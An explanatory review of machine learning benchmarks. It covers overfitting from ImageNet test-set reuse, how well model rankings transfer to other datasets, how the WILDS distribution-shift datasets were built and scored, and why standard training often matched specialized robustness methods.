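The worst case of 14 points applies to yes-or-no tasks, but ImageNet has 1,000 categories. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one on a yes-or-no task, but leaves 999 possibilities on ImageNet. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the number of tests needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of categories.

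They also tried to overfit to ImageNet on purpose. They started from a good model and used the test scores to choose among its top few guesses for each image, which an honest researcher is unlikely to do by accident. After 5,000 tests, their best attack had gained about 3 points, while the formula √(k/n) would allow 32.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that ImageNet networks also tend to get the same images wrong, far more often than their accuracies alone would imply. If two networks succeed on nearly the same images, a test set that happens to favor one also favors the other, so testing the second adds little to the chance of a misleadingly high score. By accounting for this similarity, Mania and colleagues could guarantee accurate scores for about four times as many models as before.

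The overlap also makes comparisons more precise. If two models with accuracies of 75% and 76% made their mistakes independently, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 0.27 points. If one is right and the other wrong on only 5% of images, the standard error is 0.10 points.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt had earlier suggested that researchers mostly pay attention to results that beat the previous best. Researchers would then learn little from the many scores that fall short, so they would have less information to overfit with. Mania and colleagues think several of these explanations are probably true, but the experiments don't show how much each contributes.

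### Why the order held when the scores fell

The explanations so far concern reuse, but they do not show why harder pictures should leave the order of models intact. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of this. Give every image a difficulty and every network a skill, and let the chance of a right answer depend only on skill minus difficulty. If difficulties follow a bell curve with average μ and spread σ, a network with skill s has accuracy

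Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 (the cumulative normal distribution). More skill means higher accuracy whatever μ and σ are, so every test set puts the networks in the same order. With σ = 1, for example, making the images half a unit harder lowers one network from 75% to 63% and another from 80% to 69%. Both scores fall by more than ten points, and the gap between them grows a little, much as on the rebuilt test set.

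Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It assumes one number captures everything a network is good at. If one network is better at animals and another at vehicles, their ranking depends on how many of the test images show animals.

ImageNet's images may be relatively easy to classify. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt compared ImageNet with LAIONet, a version of it built by searching web pictures by their captions. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on LAIONet. Shirali and Hardt suggest this is because ImageNet's workers looked at each picture before accepting it, which favored stereotypical examples in a way that searching by caption does not.

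Hardt generalizes from such results in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He writes that rankings replicate to a surprising degree while absolute scores do not, even between similar datasets, and concludes that rankings are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. On this view, a model's 75% accuracy on ImageNet is a poor guide to its accuracy on other data, but the benchmark is still useful if it identifies the better method.

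### ImageNet's networks on other datasets

The rebuilt test set had the same 1,000 categories as ImageNet, so it was only a mild test of whether progress carried over. In 2019 Simon Kornblith and colleagues at Google tested 16 networks with different ImageNet scores on 12 other image datasets. ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with average performance on these datasets when they fine-tuned the networks on each dataset's own training images, and 0.99 when they kept the networks fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top. However, most of the datasets were standard ones from computer vision research, and all the networks had first been trained on ImageNet's images.

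Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, removed that last advantage. They point out that when Kornblith's team trained the networks from scratch, the networks' ranking on small, older datasets such as Caltech 101 and PASCAL followed their ImageNet ranking less closely, though the correlation was still strong. Salaudeen and Hardt's dataset, ImageNot, matches ImageNet only in size. They chose nouns from WordNet that do not overlap with ImageNet's categories, such as "cleats" and "batter". For each noun, they used a language model to search more than five billion captioned web images for captions close in meaning to its dictionary definition, and nobody checked the labels. A network they trained to tell which of the two datasets a picture came from was right 97% of the time.

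They then trained nine well-known network designs on ImageNot from scratch, ranging from AlexNet to models of the early 2020s. They knew which ranking to expect, so to avoid adjusting the training until it appeared, they set the same tuning budget for all nine in advance. Accuracies ran from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the ranking was identical. Relative improvements over AlexNet were also nearly the same on the two datasets, with a slope of 1.01 when plotted against each other. On both, the best network classified about one and a half times as many images correctly as AlexNet.

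This is the best evidence that a different large dataset would have led researchers to the same designs. But it is weaker than the perfect match suggests, because Salaudeen and Hardt picked popular designs that are widely available in software libraries. A network that did well on ImageNet and badly on everything else is unlikely to have become popular, so the sample probably leaves out the most likely exceptions.

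Salaudeen and Hardt pre-trained each design on either ImageNet or ImageNot, then retrained only its last layer on labeled images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten categories. The networks pre-trained on ImageNet did notably better. Careful labeling may therefore have improved what networks learned from ImageNet, even if a messy dataset would have ranked the designs just as well.

### What faulty labels do to measured gains

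Random errors in the labels don't necessarily change a ranking. On a yes-or-no task where 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a model with a true accuracy of 80% scores 74%, and one with 70% scores 66%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the better model is still ahead. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's group also proved that when annotators are unreliable, collecting just one label per image is best for ranking. The same number of labels then covers more images.

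Many of the faults in ImageNet's labels are systematic. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) traces them to how the labels were collected. Each image has one label even if it shows several objects, and workers saw only one proposed label at a time. A worker might accept "quill" for a picture of a feather boa because they didn't see "feather boa" as an alternative. A few categories are also practically duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "laptop" and "notebook". Shankar's team estimated that about 20% of ImageNet's images have several plausible labels (cited in Freiesleben and Zezulka).

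To find out how much this mattered, Beyer and colleagues made new labels for the same 50,000 test images. They had a group of models propose labels for each image and kept the old label wherever all the models agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged every proposed label. The team then dropped 3,163 images that had no label left, so the new set has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. A model's answer counts as right if it matches any of an image's labels.

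Each point gained on the old labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. Some of the stronger models had learned to predict which object ImageNet's labelers would name, which is of no use outside ImageNet. Photographs labelled "desktop computer", for example, usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, and ImageNet has a category for each. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match ImageNet's choice about 30% of the time, but two of the best models matched it 71% of the time.

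This result can be reconciled with the rebuilt test set, where gains carried over in full. That set also had one label per image, produced by the same procedure, so a model that had learned the labelers' habits could benefit from them there too. Beyer and colleagues also tested newer and stronger models. By 2020, human raters on average preferred the best models' answers to the ImageNet labels when the two disagreed. Beyer and colleagues concluded that the old labels were nearing the end of their usefulness, but that ImageNet's images could still make a good benchmark with the new labels.

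### Small leads and unfamiliar images

Rankings are least reliable when models have similar scores. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models that had learned from ImageNet's pictures without labels, each with a final classifier trained on the labels. The top seven were within 2.3 points of one another on ImageNet. On the test set that Recht and colleagues had built, no model moved by more than three places. On black-and-white sketches of the same categories, the leader, DINO, fell to eighth place with 19% accuracy, while the third-placed model, MoCo, came first with 26%. A user could not have predicted this from the ImageNet scores, where DINO was 0.7 points ahead of MoCo.

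Larger leads on ImageNet can also fail to carry over when the images come from a specialized field. In 2023 Alex Fang, Simon Kornblith and Ludwig Schmidt fine-tuned networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six datasets collected to solve practical problems, such as identifying animals in camera-trap photographs. On several of these datasets, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently perform better. For some tasks, varying the training images helped even when switching to a better network did not. DeepLearning.AI's *ImageNet Performance No Panacea* reports that Stanford researchers fine-tuned ImageNet networks on X-rays and found no correlation between ImageNet accuracy and performance on the X-rays.

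In the largest of these comparisons, Stevens (2025) tested 46 pre-trained models on *BioBench*, a set of nine ecology tasks with 3.1 million images. The tasks include naming plants from dried specimens, recognizing animal behavior in drone video and telling individual beluga whales apart. Stevens kept the models fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top of each, using labelled images from the target task. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and BioBench score was 0.55, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order and 0 would mean no relation. Among models with ImageNet accuracy above 75%, the correlation was 0.42.

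Stevens calculates from this that ranking models by ImageNet accuracy puts the worse of two models first about 22% of the time, and about 30% of the time among models above 75%. These figures come from a formula for Kendall's rank correlation, but Stevens used Spearman's, so the true shares are probably nearer 30% and 35%. The drop from 0.55 to 0.42 is weak evidence that ImageNet has become less informative for the best models, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (0.45 to 0.64 for all models, 0.15 to 0.65 for those above 75%) and correlations usually shrink when the range of scores is narrow. Still, 0.55 is far below the perfect agreement on ImageNot.

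The two studies differ partly because they compare different things. Salaudeen and Hardt trained every design on the same images, so only the design could make one better than another. Stevens compared finished models that had learned from very different data. BioCLIP 2, which its developers trained on pictures of living things, scores 80.0% on ImageNet and averages 41.7 on BioBench. DINOv2, a general-purpose model, scores 86.7% on ImageNet but has the same BioBench average. Hardt's thesis could be right about designs and still be a poor guide for an ecologist choosing a model to download. Among the models that Stevens lists as the best of their families, however, SigLIP 2 scores highest on both benchmarks.

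### Which conclusions ImageNet supports

Freiesleben and Zezulka sort these findings using validity theory, which psychologists developed for interpreting test scores. An intelligence test records how well someone did on a set of puzzles. An employer who wants to infer job performance from the score needs further assumptions, and evidence for each. Freiesleben and Zezulka similarly divide the claim that ImageNet scores measure progress in image classification into three steps: from ImageNet's test images to similar images, from there to other benchmarks, and finally to image classification in general.

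They consider the step to similar images well supported, with some remaining concern about reuse. The step to other benchmarks works for rankings but not for scores, because accuracy changes so much with the choice of pictures. The step to image classification in general is plausible within limits. ImageNet covers many kinds of object, but its categories come from an English word list and its pictures from the web, and the contest's top-5 rule can reward odd answers. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a model that answers "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" gets full marks, while a model that names two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, even if the dog is sitting in a street.

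Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore limit the claim to rankings, which they think are enough to justify using ImageNet to track engineering progress in computer vision. The evidence supports them for the designs of the 2010s on everyday photographs. But the claim should be narrower for specialized images, given the results from ecology and medicine. A hospital choosing between two networks for reading X-rays should compare them on its own X-rays, whatever their ImageNet scores.

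## How was WILDS built, and what does it measure?

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets for testing models under distribution shift, such as the change of scene when an ecologist sets up a new wildlife camera. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) started with datasets that specialists had already collected, and re-split most of them so that the test data would show a realistic shift. A standard model did much worse under the shift on all ten datasets. The exact size of each drop is less certain, because it depends on what the score under shift is compared with.

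### Recolored digits and cartoons

Researchers were already studying distribution shift before 2020, but most of the early datasets were small, and the popular tests created the shift artificially. Colored MNIST changes the colors of MNIST's handwritten digits. ImageNet-C adds noise to ImageNet's photographs. In PACS, a model learns to recognize objects in cartoons and other stylized pictures and is then tested on photographs.

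Artificial shifts are convenient because the researcher knows exactly what changed, and some of the lessons carry over to practice. For example, training on artificially blurred pictures improved results on naturally blurry photographs. But nobody would train a model for photographs only on cartoons. Koh and colleagues give the similar example of a pedestrian detector trained only on daytime pictures and then used at night. Any reasonable training set for a real detector would include both day and night pictures.

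More seriously, a model can do well under one kind of shift and fail under another. Earlier studies had found models that did well on corrupted images but badly on photographs from a different dataset. One method that helped on a standard vision dataset consistently made models less robust on satellite images. A benchmark of recolored digits might therefore lead researchers to keep methods that fail in practice and drop ones that would have worked.

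### The ten datasets

| Dataset | Input | Prediction | Domain | Type of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Camera-trap photograph | Animal species | Camera | Domain generalization |
| Camelyon17 | Patch of a lymph-node slide | Tumor or not | Hospital | Domain generalization |
| RxRx1 | Microscope image of cells | Which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received | Experimental batch | Domain generalization |
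| OGB-MolPCBA | Structure of a molecule | Results of 128 laboratory tests | Scaffold (a group of similarly built molecules) | Domain generalization |
| GlobalWheat | Photograph of a wheat field | Position of each wheat head | Photo session (place, time and sensor) | Domain generalization |
| CivilComments | Online comment | Toxic or not | Demographic groups the comment mentions | Subpopulation shift |
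| FMoW | Satellite image | Type of building or land use | Year and world region | Hybrid |
| PovertyMap | Satellite image | Wealth of a village | Country, and urban or rural | Hybrid |
| Amazon | Product review | Star rating | Reviewer | Hybrid |
| Py150 | Python code | Next piece of code | Code repository | Hybrid |

The smallest dataset has 6,515 wheat photographs and the largest has about 540,000 product reviews. Some of the shifts are easy to see, like the different backgrounds of two wildlife cameras. Others come from conditions that the people collecting the data tried to control. The laboratory behind RxRx1 ran the same experiment 51 times, and small differences in conditions such as temperature and humidity still changed how the cells looked.

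### From raw photographs to an official split

A camera trap takes a burst of pictures when heat or motion sets it off. The photographs in iWildCam come from the Wildlife Conservation Society's camera traps in several countries, and about a third of the photographs show no animal. Each camera has its own fixed background and its own mix of animals, so a model can learn to associate a certain background with a certain species, but this shortcut fails on photographs from a new camera.

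The photographs had been part of a 2020 Kaggle competition. Its organizers were keeping the test set for a later contest, so Koh and colleagues used only the training photographs. They dropped the label "unknown" and removed some pictures taken indoors or with people in the background. This left 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras, with 182 possible labels, including "empty".

They then assigned whole cameras at random to three groups. The 42,791 photographs from 48 cameras became the official out-of-distribution (OOD) test set. Another 32 cameras provided 14,961 photographs for an OOD validation set, which researchers can use to adjust their models before the final test. The remaining 243 cameras provided 129,809 training photographs. The in-distribution (ID) sets contain pictures that these same 243 cameras took on other days, with 8,154 for testing and 7,314 for validation. The team kept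 each burst together, since pictures taken moments apart are nearly identical, and removed test pictures of species that were not in the training set.

The official score, macro F1, gives every species equal weight. For ocelots, say, precision is the share of the model's "ocelot" answers that are right, and recall is the share of ocelot pictures that the model finds. F1 combines the two,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

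and macro F1 is the average over all labels. Average accuracy would mostly reflect empty pictures and common animals such as the ocellated turkey, while conservationists often care most about rare species. The choice matters a great deal here. On new cameras, the standard model's average accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%, but its macro F1 fell from 47.0 to 31.0, which suggests that the rarer species suffered most.

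### Training and test data as mixtures

Koh and colleagues describe all ten problems with the same mathematics. There are D domains, and each domain d has its own distribution P_d. The training and test data are two mixtures of these distributions:

P_train = q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + … + q_D P_D

P_test = r₁P₁ + r₂P₂ + … + r_D P_D

The weights q and r are each domain's shares of the two mixtures, and the shift is the difference between them. In domain generalization, the training and test mixtures have no domains in common. For example, the training data includes no images from the cameras in iWildCam's OOD test set. The usual score is an average over the test data.

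In a subpopulation shift, every domain in the test data also appears in the training data, but in different proportions. Suppose 90% of the training comments come from a group on which a model makes 5% errors, and 10% from a group on which it makes 40%. The average error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%, which looks acceptable. If the two groups became equally common, the average would rise to 22.5%. No mixture of the two groups could raise it above 40%, so the worst-group error is an upper bound on the average error.

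CivilComments does not fit the definition perfectly, because one comment can mention several groups. Koh and colleagues score a model on 16 overlapping sets of comments, one toxic and one non-toxic set for each of eight identities, and report the lowest accuracy. Scoring toxic and non-toxic comments separately shows whether a model gets many harmless comments wrong just because they mention, for instance, Black people.

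The hybrid datasets combine both kinds of shift. In FMoW, models train on satellite images from before 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 onwards. A model's score is its accuracy in whichever of five world regions it does worst. On held-out images from before 2013, the standard model was right 69% of the time in Africa, more often than in Europe, Asia or the Americas. On the later images, its accuracy was 32% in Africa and 55% to 59% in the other regions. Comparing regions on the earlier images alone would have missed this problem, and comparing only average accuracy between the two periods would have shown a modest drop, from 59.7% to 53.0%.

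### Three conditions for including a dataset

Koh and colleagues included a dataset only if the distribution shift made a standard model perform much worse, the problem was realistic, and the training data contained enough information to make a solution possible.

WILDS judges realism separately for the data, the task and its score, and the split between training and test data. Py150 shows why the choice of score matters. Programmers use autocomplete mainly for the names of classes and methods, so the official score counts only those, and it drops by 7.5 points in new repositories. If the score counted all pieces of code, including punctuation that is much the same everywhere, the drop would be 4.9 points.

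A low score on WILDS does not always mean that the practical problem is unsolved, partly because Koh and colleagues gave up some realism for convenience. In an earlier Kaggle contest on the RxRx1 data, the best entrants identified the genetic treatments in new batches almost perfectly, while the standard model in WILDS got 29.9% right. To make the dataset manageable, Koh and colleagues had cropped the images, kept three of the six color channels and used a smaller network. The contest's entrants also combined several images of the same cells and exploited the fixed layout of the experiments, which would not help with cells in general.

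Koh and colleagues call the third condition "potential leverage". No method can prepare a model for arbitrary changes, so the training data must contain some information about what varies and what stays the same. Every WILDS dataset therefore has several training domains and labels each training example by domain. A method could compare images from the 243 training cameras and learn to ignore the background. Camelyon17 has much less to compare because its training slides come from only three hospitals, although most of the variation between hospitals probably comes from how they stain their slides.

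### How much of the drop comes from the shift?

The obvious way to measure the damage is to compare a model's score on familiar data with its score on new data, but the new data may simply be harder. Suppose a model scores 80 in the region where it was trained and 60 in another region. If the same kind of model scores only 65 in the other region even when it was trained there, then most of the 20-point drop has nothing to do with the shift:

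80 − 60 = (80 − 65) + (65 − 60) = 15 + 5

The other region is 15 points harder for every model, and the shift accounts for 5 points. In a summary, Stanford AI Lab calls measuring the gap "an important but subtle problem".

Training a second model entirely on data from the new region would give the cleanest comparison, but it requires as much labelled data from the new region as from the original one, and none of the ten datasets had enough. Where they could, Koh and colleagues used a mixed-to-test comparison instead. They trained the second model on a mix, replacing part of the original training data with data from the test distribution and keeping the total about the same, then tested both models on the remaining test data. This may still understate the effect of the shift, because the second model has to learn both distributions at once.

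On GlobalWheat, the correction removed about half of the apparent drop. A model trained on European fields scored 77.1 on other pictures from the same fields and 51.2 on fields in North America and Australia, a difference of 25.9 points. Koh and colleagues then moved half of the test pictures into the training set. On the other half, a model trained on the new set scored 63.3 and the original model scored 49.6, a gap of 13.7 points. Some fields were hard for both models. In one session in Arizona, where leaves hid many of the wheat heads, the new model scored 34.7 even though it had trained on pictures from that session.

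The correction can also widen the gap. On RxRx1, the simple comparison gave a drop of 6.0 points and the mixed one gave 9.9, mainly because the familiar test images happened to include more of a cell type on which the model was less accurate.

For three datasets, the official figure is a train-to-train comparison, which tests one model on held-out data from its training domains and on data from the new domains. This is reasonable for iWildCam and Py150, where the test cameras and repositories were chosen at random, so neither set of domains should be harder on average. But the sets can still differ in difficulty by chance. The standard model's macro F1 was 37.4 on iWildCam's 32 validation cameras and 31.0 on its 48 test cameras, although Koh and colleagues drew both groups in the same way. The scores differed partly because they tuned the model on the validation cameras and partly because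 the two groups of cameras photographed different species.

| Dataset | Score | Comparison | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| RxRx1 | Accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Average precision | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Detection accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
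| CivilComments | Accuracy on the worst group | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| FMoW | Accuracy in the worst region | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap | Correlation with true wealth (lower of urban and rural) | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Amazon | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
| Py150 | Accuracy on class and method names | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

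OGB-MolPCBA needed another solution because each molecule in its test set has a unique scaffold, which leaves no others with that scaffold to move into training. Koh and colleagues compared the official split with a random split that ignores scaffolds. They scored models by average precision, which is higher when a model more consistently ranks molecules that test positive above those that do not.

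The gaps for CivilComments and Amazon are the hardest to interpret because they compare the worst-served groups with the average over everyone. Some groups will always be below average, if only by chance. Koh and colleagues calculated that even if the model were equally good for all Amazon reviewers, accuracy for the one at the 10th percentile would be only 65.4%, because each reviewer has just 75 test reviews. Chance therefore accounts for 6.5 points of the 18.1-point gap. Some reviewers may also write reviews that give little indication of their star rating, which no model could fix. Testing on reviewers who were not in the training data had a comparatively small effect, lowering accuracy at the 10th percentile from 57.3% to 53.8%.

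### Rules for comparing methods

WILDS has a public leaderboard and a software package that downloads the data and calculates the scores. The main ranking compares training methods, so entries are supposed to use the default models and no outside data. Entries with other models or extra training data go in a separate ranking. The default models for camera traps, cells, wheat and land use are all networks pre-trained on ImageNet. Researchers are supposed to tune their methods on the validation domains and use the test domains only for the final score. Koh and colleagues also ask for both ID and OOD results, since a method can raise the OOD score just by improving the model overall.

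A later version of the benchmark added unlabelled data to eight of the datasets. According to the WILDS website, the labelled data and scoring rules did not change, so researchers can still compare new results with old ones.

### Datasets that did not qualify

Koh and colleagues also report on several datasets they examined but left out. One contains records of New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped pedestrians on suspicion of carrying a weapon. The task is to predict from an officer's observations whether the person had one. Koh and colleagues oppose the policy and any automated version of it, but wanted to study realistic policing data. When a model was set to find 60% of all weapons, 36% of the white pedestrians it flagged had a weapon, compared with 13.5% of the Black pedestrians it flagged.

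Black and Hispanic pedestrians made up more than 90% of the stops, so this was not a typical subpopulation shift, in which a model neglects a small group. When Koh and colleagues trained a model only on stops of Black pedestrians, keeping the total number the same, the figure for that group was 13.1%, no better than before. They concluded that the data for some groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing. A method for handling distribution shift could not have corrected this noise.

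In another candidate, the task was to predict where proteins that switch genes on and off bind to DNA in a cell type the model had not seen. For a protein called MAX, a model scored 68.3 on familiar cell types and 45.0 on liver cells, while a model trained on liver cells scored 57.6 on them. So 10.7 points of the 23.3-point drop came from liver cells being harder, and 12.6 came from the shift. That is still a large effect, but it depended on the choice of liver cells. When each cell type was used in turn as the test set, the average difference for MAX was not significant.

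A second protein, JUND, had a larger average gap, but here the network apparently could not fit all the cell types at once, either because it was too small or because the inputs lacked some necessary information. Models trained on several cell types scored 54.1 on those same types, while models trained and tested on a single type averaged 62.4. Better training for new cell types would hardly help if the model could not predict well on the types it was trained on.

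Some plausible shifts did little harm. On pictures from car cameras, a model that had to say which kinds of objects were present was right 87.1% of the time on a mixture of day and night scenes, and 89.7% without the daytime scenes. In *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, the slides for a talk on WILDS, David, Kundaje and colleagues note that there was no substantial drop if the training set was diverse enough. Accuracy fell by one point between pictures from New York and pictures from California. Other researchers had found larger drops on the same pictures when a model had to draw a box around each object, so the drops may have been small here because the task was easier. Shifts over time in reviews also did little harm. The largest yearly drop due to the shift was 1.1 points on Amazon and 3.1 on Yelp.

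### What selecting for large drops does to the results

All ten WILDS datasets show a large drop because Koh and colleagues left out those that did not. The table of gaps therefore does not show how much distribution shift usually reduces performance. Results on the car pictures and the reviews suggest that many realistic shifts are mild, at least when the task is easy or the training data are varied.

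Within Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues also selected the test hospital, choosing the one whose slides looked the most distinctive. The standard model was 84.9% accurate on the validation hospital and 70.3% on the test hospital. If the two hospitals had been swapped, the reported drop might have been closer to 8 points than to 23. The validation figure is somewhat inflated, though, because the team used that hospital to decide when to stop training. Results on the test hospital also varied by several points between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. A model's accuracy at one new hospital is therefore weak evidence of how accurate it would be at another.

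The choice of datasets biases comparisons between methods less. Koh and colleagues picked datasets on which standard training did badly, which should, if anything, favor other methods. The choice therefore cannot explain why most specialized methods did no better than standard training.

Even a better method may not be able to close a large gap. The score of 63.3 on wheat came from a model that had seen labelled pictures from the test fields. A model trained only on European pictures may not have enough information to do as well, since the training set lacks some of the wheat varieties and camera sensors found elsewhere. Koh and colleagues say only that they hope the variation among the European fields is sufficient.

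## Did methods designed for distribution shift improve results on WILDS?

Methods designed for distribution shift mostly did not improve results on WILDS. When Koh and colleagues tried three well-known methods, standard training (ERM) had the highest score on eight of the ten datasets, and the methods clearly helped only on the dataset of online comments. A follow-up study tested methods that also learn from unlabelled data and found clear gains on two of eight datasets. Nearly all the methods in the follow-up beat ERM on an older benchmark of photographs and sketches, so success on that benchmark was a poor predictor of success on realistic shifts.

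### Three ways to use domain labels

ERM ignores which hospital or camera an example came from. CORAL, IRM and Group DRO each use this information differently. CORAL and IRM are easier to understand if we view a network as two parts. The first part turns an input into a list of numbers, called features, and the second is a simple classifier that turns the features into an answer.

CORAL (correlation alignment), which Baochen Sun and Kate Saenko introduced in 2016, tries to make the features look alike in every domain. For two domains a and b, the WILDS version minimizes

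average error + λ × (‖μ_a − μ_b‖² + ‖C_a − C_b‖²)

Here μ lists the average of each feature in a domain, C records how the features vary together (their covariances), and each term in double bars is a sum of squared differences. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose one feature measures how dark a slide is, and it averages 0.8 at one hospital and 0.2 at another. That adds 0.36 to the penalty, which pushes the network toward features that do not depend on the stain. But CORAL also penalizes differences that ought to exist, such as those between the features from a wildlife camera that mostly photographs monkeys and one that mostly photographs cattle.

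IRM (invariant risk minimization), from 2019, allows the features to differ between domains as long as the same classifier is best in all of them. Let R_d(w, φ) be the average error in domain d of a classifier w that works on features φ. IRM looks for features φ and a single classifier w such that

w minimizes R_d(w, φ) for every training domain d

Suppose 90% of one camera's pictures of muddy ground contain wild pigs, but only 60% of another's do. The best classifier for the first camera would rely on mud more than the best one for the second, so IRM should drop mud. A pig's outline indicates a pig at both cameras, so IRM can keep it. In practice, IRM adds a training penalty for features whose best classifiers differ between domains.

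Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) changes what training tries to minimize. Instead of the average error over all examples, it minimizes the error in the worst domain:

minimize the largest of R₁(f), R₂(f), …, R_D(f)

The model in the earlier example had 5% errors on 90% of the comments and 40% on the rest, or 8.5% on average. A second model with 10% and 15% errors would average 10.5%. The first model is better under ERM's objective, which is the average error, and the second is better under Group DRO's, which is the error on the worst domain. During training, Group DRO gives more weight to whichever domain currently has the largest error.

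Shiori Sagawa and Pang Wei Koh, who led the work on WILDS, had earlier helped develop Group DRO for neural networks, and Saenko co-authored the follow-up. The people who ran these tests therefore had little motive to make the methods look bad.

### The 2021 comparison

Koh and colleagues trained all three methods with the same default models as ERM and tuned them on the validation domains. The table gives each method's official score under distribution shift.

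| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (camera traps) | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 (tumors) | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 (cells) | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| OGB-MolPCBA (molecules) | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| GlobalWheat (wheat heads) | 51.2 | not run | not run | 47.9 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
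| FMoW (land use) | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap (village wealth) | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Py150 (code) | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

ERM scored higher in 24 of these 28 comparisons, but some of the differences are small relative to the variation between training runs. On the tumor images, the standard deviation between runs was 6 to 8 points for every method. Even with ten runs each, the difference between ERM and Group DRO would have a standard error of about 3 points, so ERM's lead of 1.9 points could easily be due to chance.

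Other losses are far too large to be explained by random variation. On the molecule dataset, ERM scored 27.2 and CORAL 17.9, with standard deviations of at most half a point. IRM's score was about half of ERM's on the camera-trap dataset and less than a third of ERM's on the cell dataset.

CORAL may have done worse than ERM on molecules because the groups it compared were too small. The training set has about 350,000 molecules spread over 45,000 scaffolds, or roughly eight per scaffold. That is far too few to estimate how hundreds of features vary together, so much of CORAL's penalty would have been noise. In the follow-up, CORAL compared only two large groups, labelled and unlabelled molecules, and scored 26.6 against 28.3 for ERM. This fits the explanation, although the follow-up also trained on much larger batches.

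### Why the online comments were different

CivilComments is the only one of the ten datasets with a pure subpopulation shift, which is the problem Group DRO was designed for. The group where ERM did worst was a small part of the training data, so it had little effect on the average error. Group DRO gave that group more weight and raised accuracy on it from 56.0% to 70.0%, which is still 22 points below ERM's average accuracy over all comments.

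CORAL and IRM also did well on the comments, but Koh and colleagues attribute the gains to their implementation of both methods, which showed the model extra examples from the minority group, rather than to the methods' penalties. In the follow-up, plain ERM reached 66.6% when training used equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. Simple rebalancing may therefore account for about three quarters of Group DRO's 14-point gain, though other training settings had also changed.

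The other nine datasets test the model on domains that weren't in its training data, a problem Group DRO's objective doesn't directly address. On the tumor images, for example, Group DRO gives the most weight to whichever of the three training hospitals is hardest, and the test hospital may have little in common with that one.

### The same result on older benchmarks

A few months before WILDS appeared, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) found in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that ERM was hard to beat on the older datasets too. Earlier papers on domain generalization had each used their own datasets, networks and way of tuning, so nobody could tell which methods worked. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight specialized methods in a common testbed called DomainBed, which had seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST, the cartoons and photographs of PACS, and a set of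 camera-trap pictures.

For each dataset, the researchers trained networks on all domains but one and tested them on the one left out. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy, and the eight other methods averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of ERM also beat the best published results of specialized methods, scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, for example. They suspected that the gains came from a larger network, more data augmentation (training on altered copies of each picture) and careful tuning. If so, many earlier papers had beaten ERM only because they compared their methods with a weak version of it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz added that their result "does not refute prior work", since the other methods might also improve with more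 effort. *ERM++* (2023) later reported that tuning ERM further put it ahead of all recent specialized methods on DomainBed.

The way of choosing settings turned out to matter more than the choice of method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways:

- They tested each candidate on held-out images from the training domains. ERM averaged 67.0%.
- They left out one training domain at a time and tested on that. ERM averaged 63.8%.
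- They tested on labelled images from the test domain itself, which a real user would not have. ERM averaged 68.9%.

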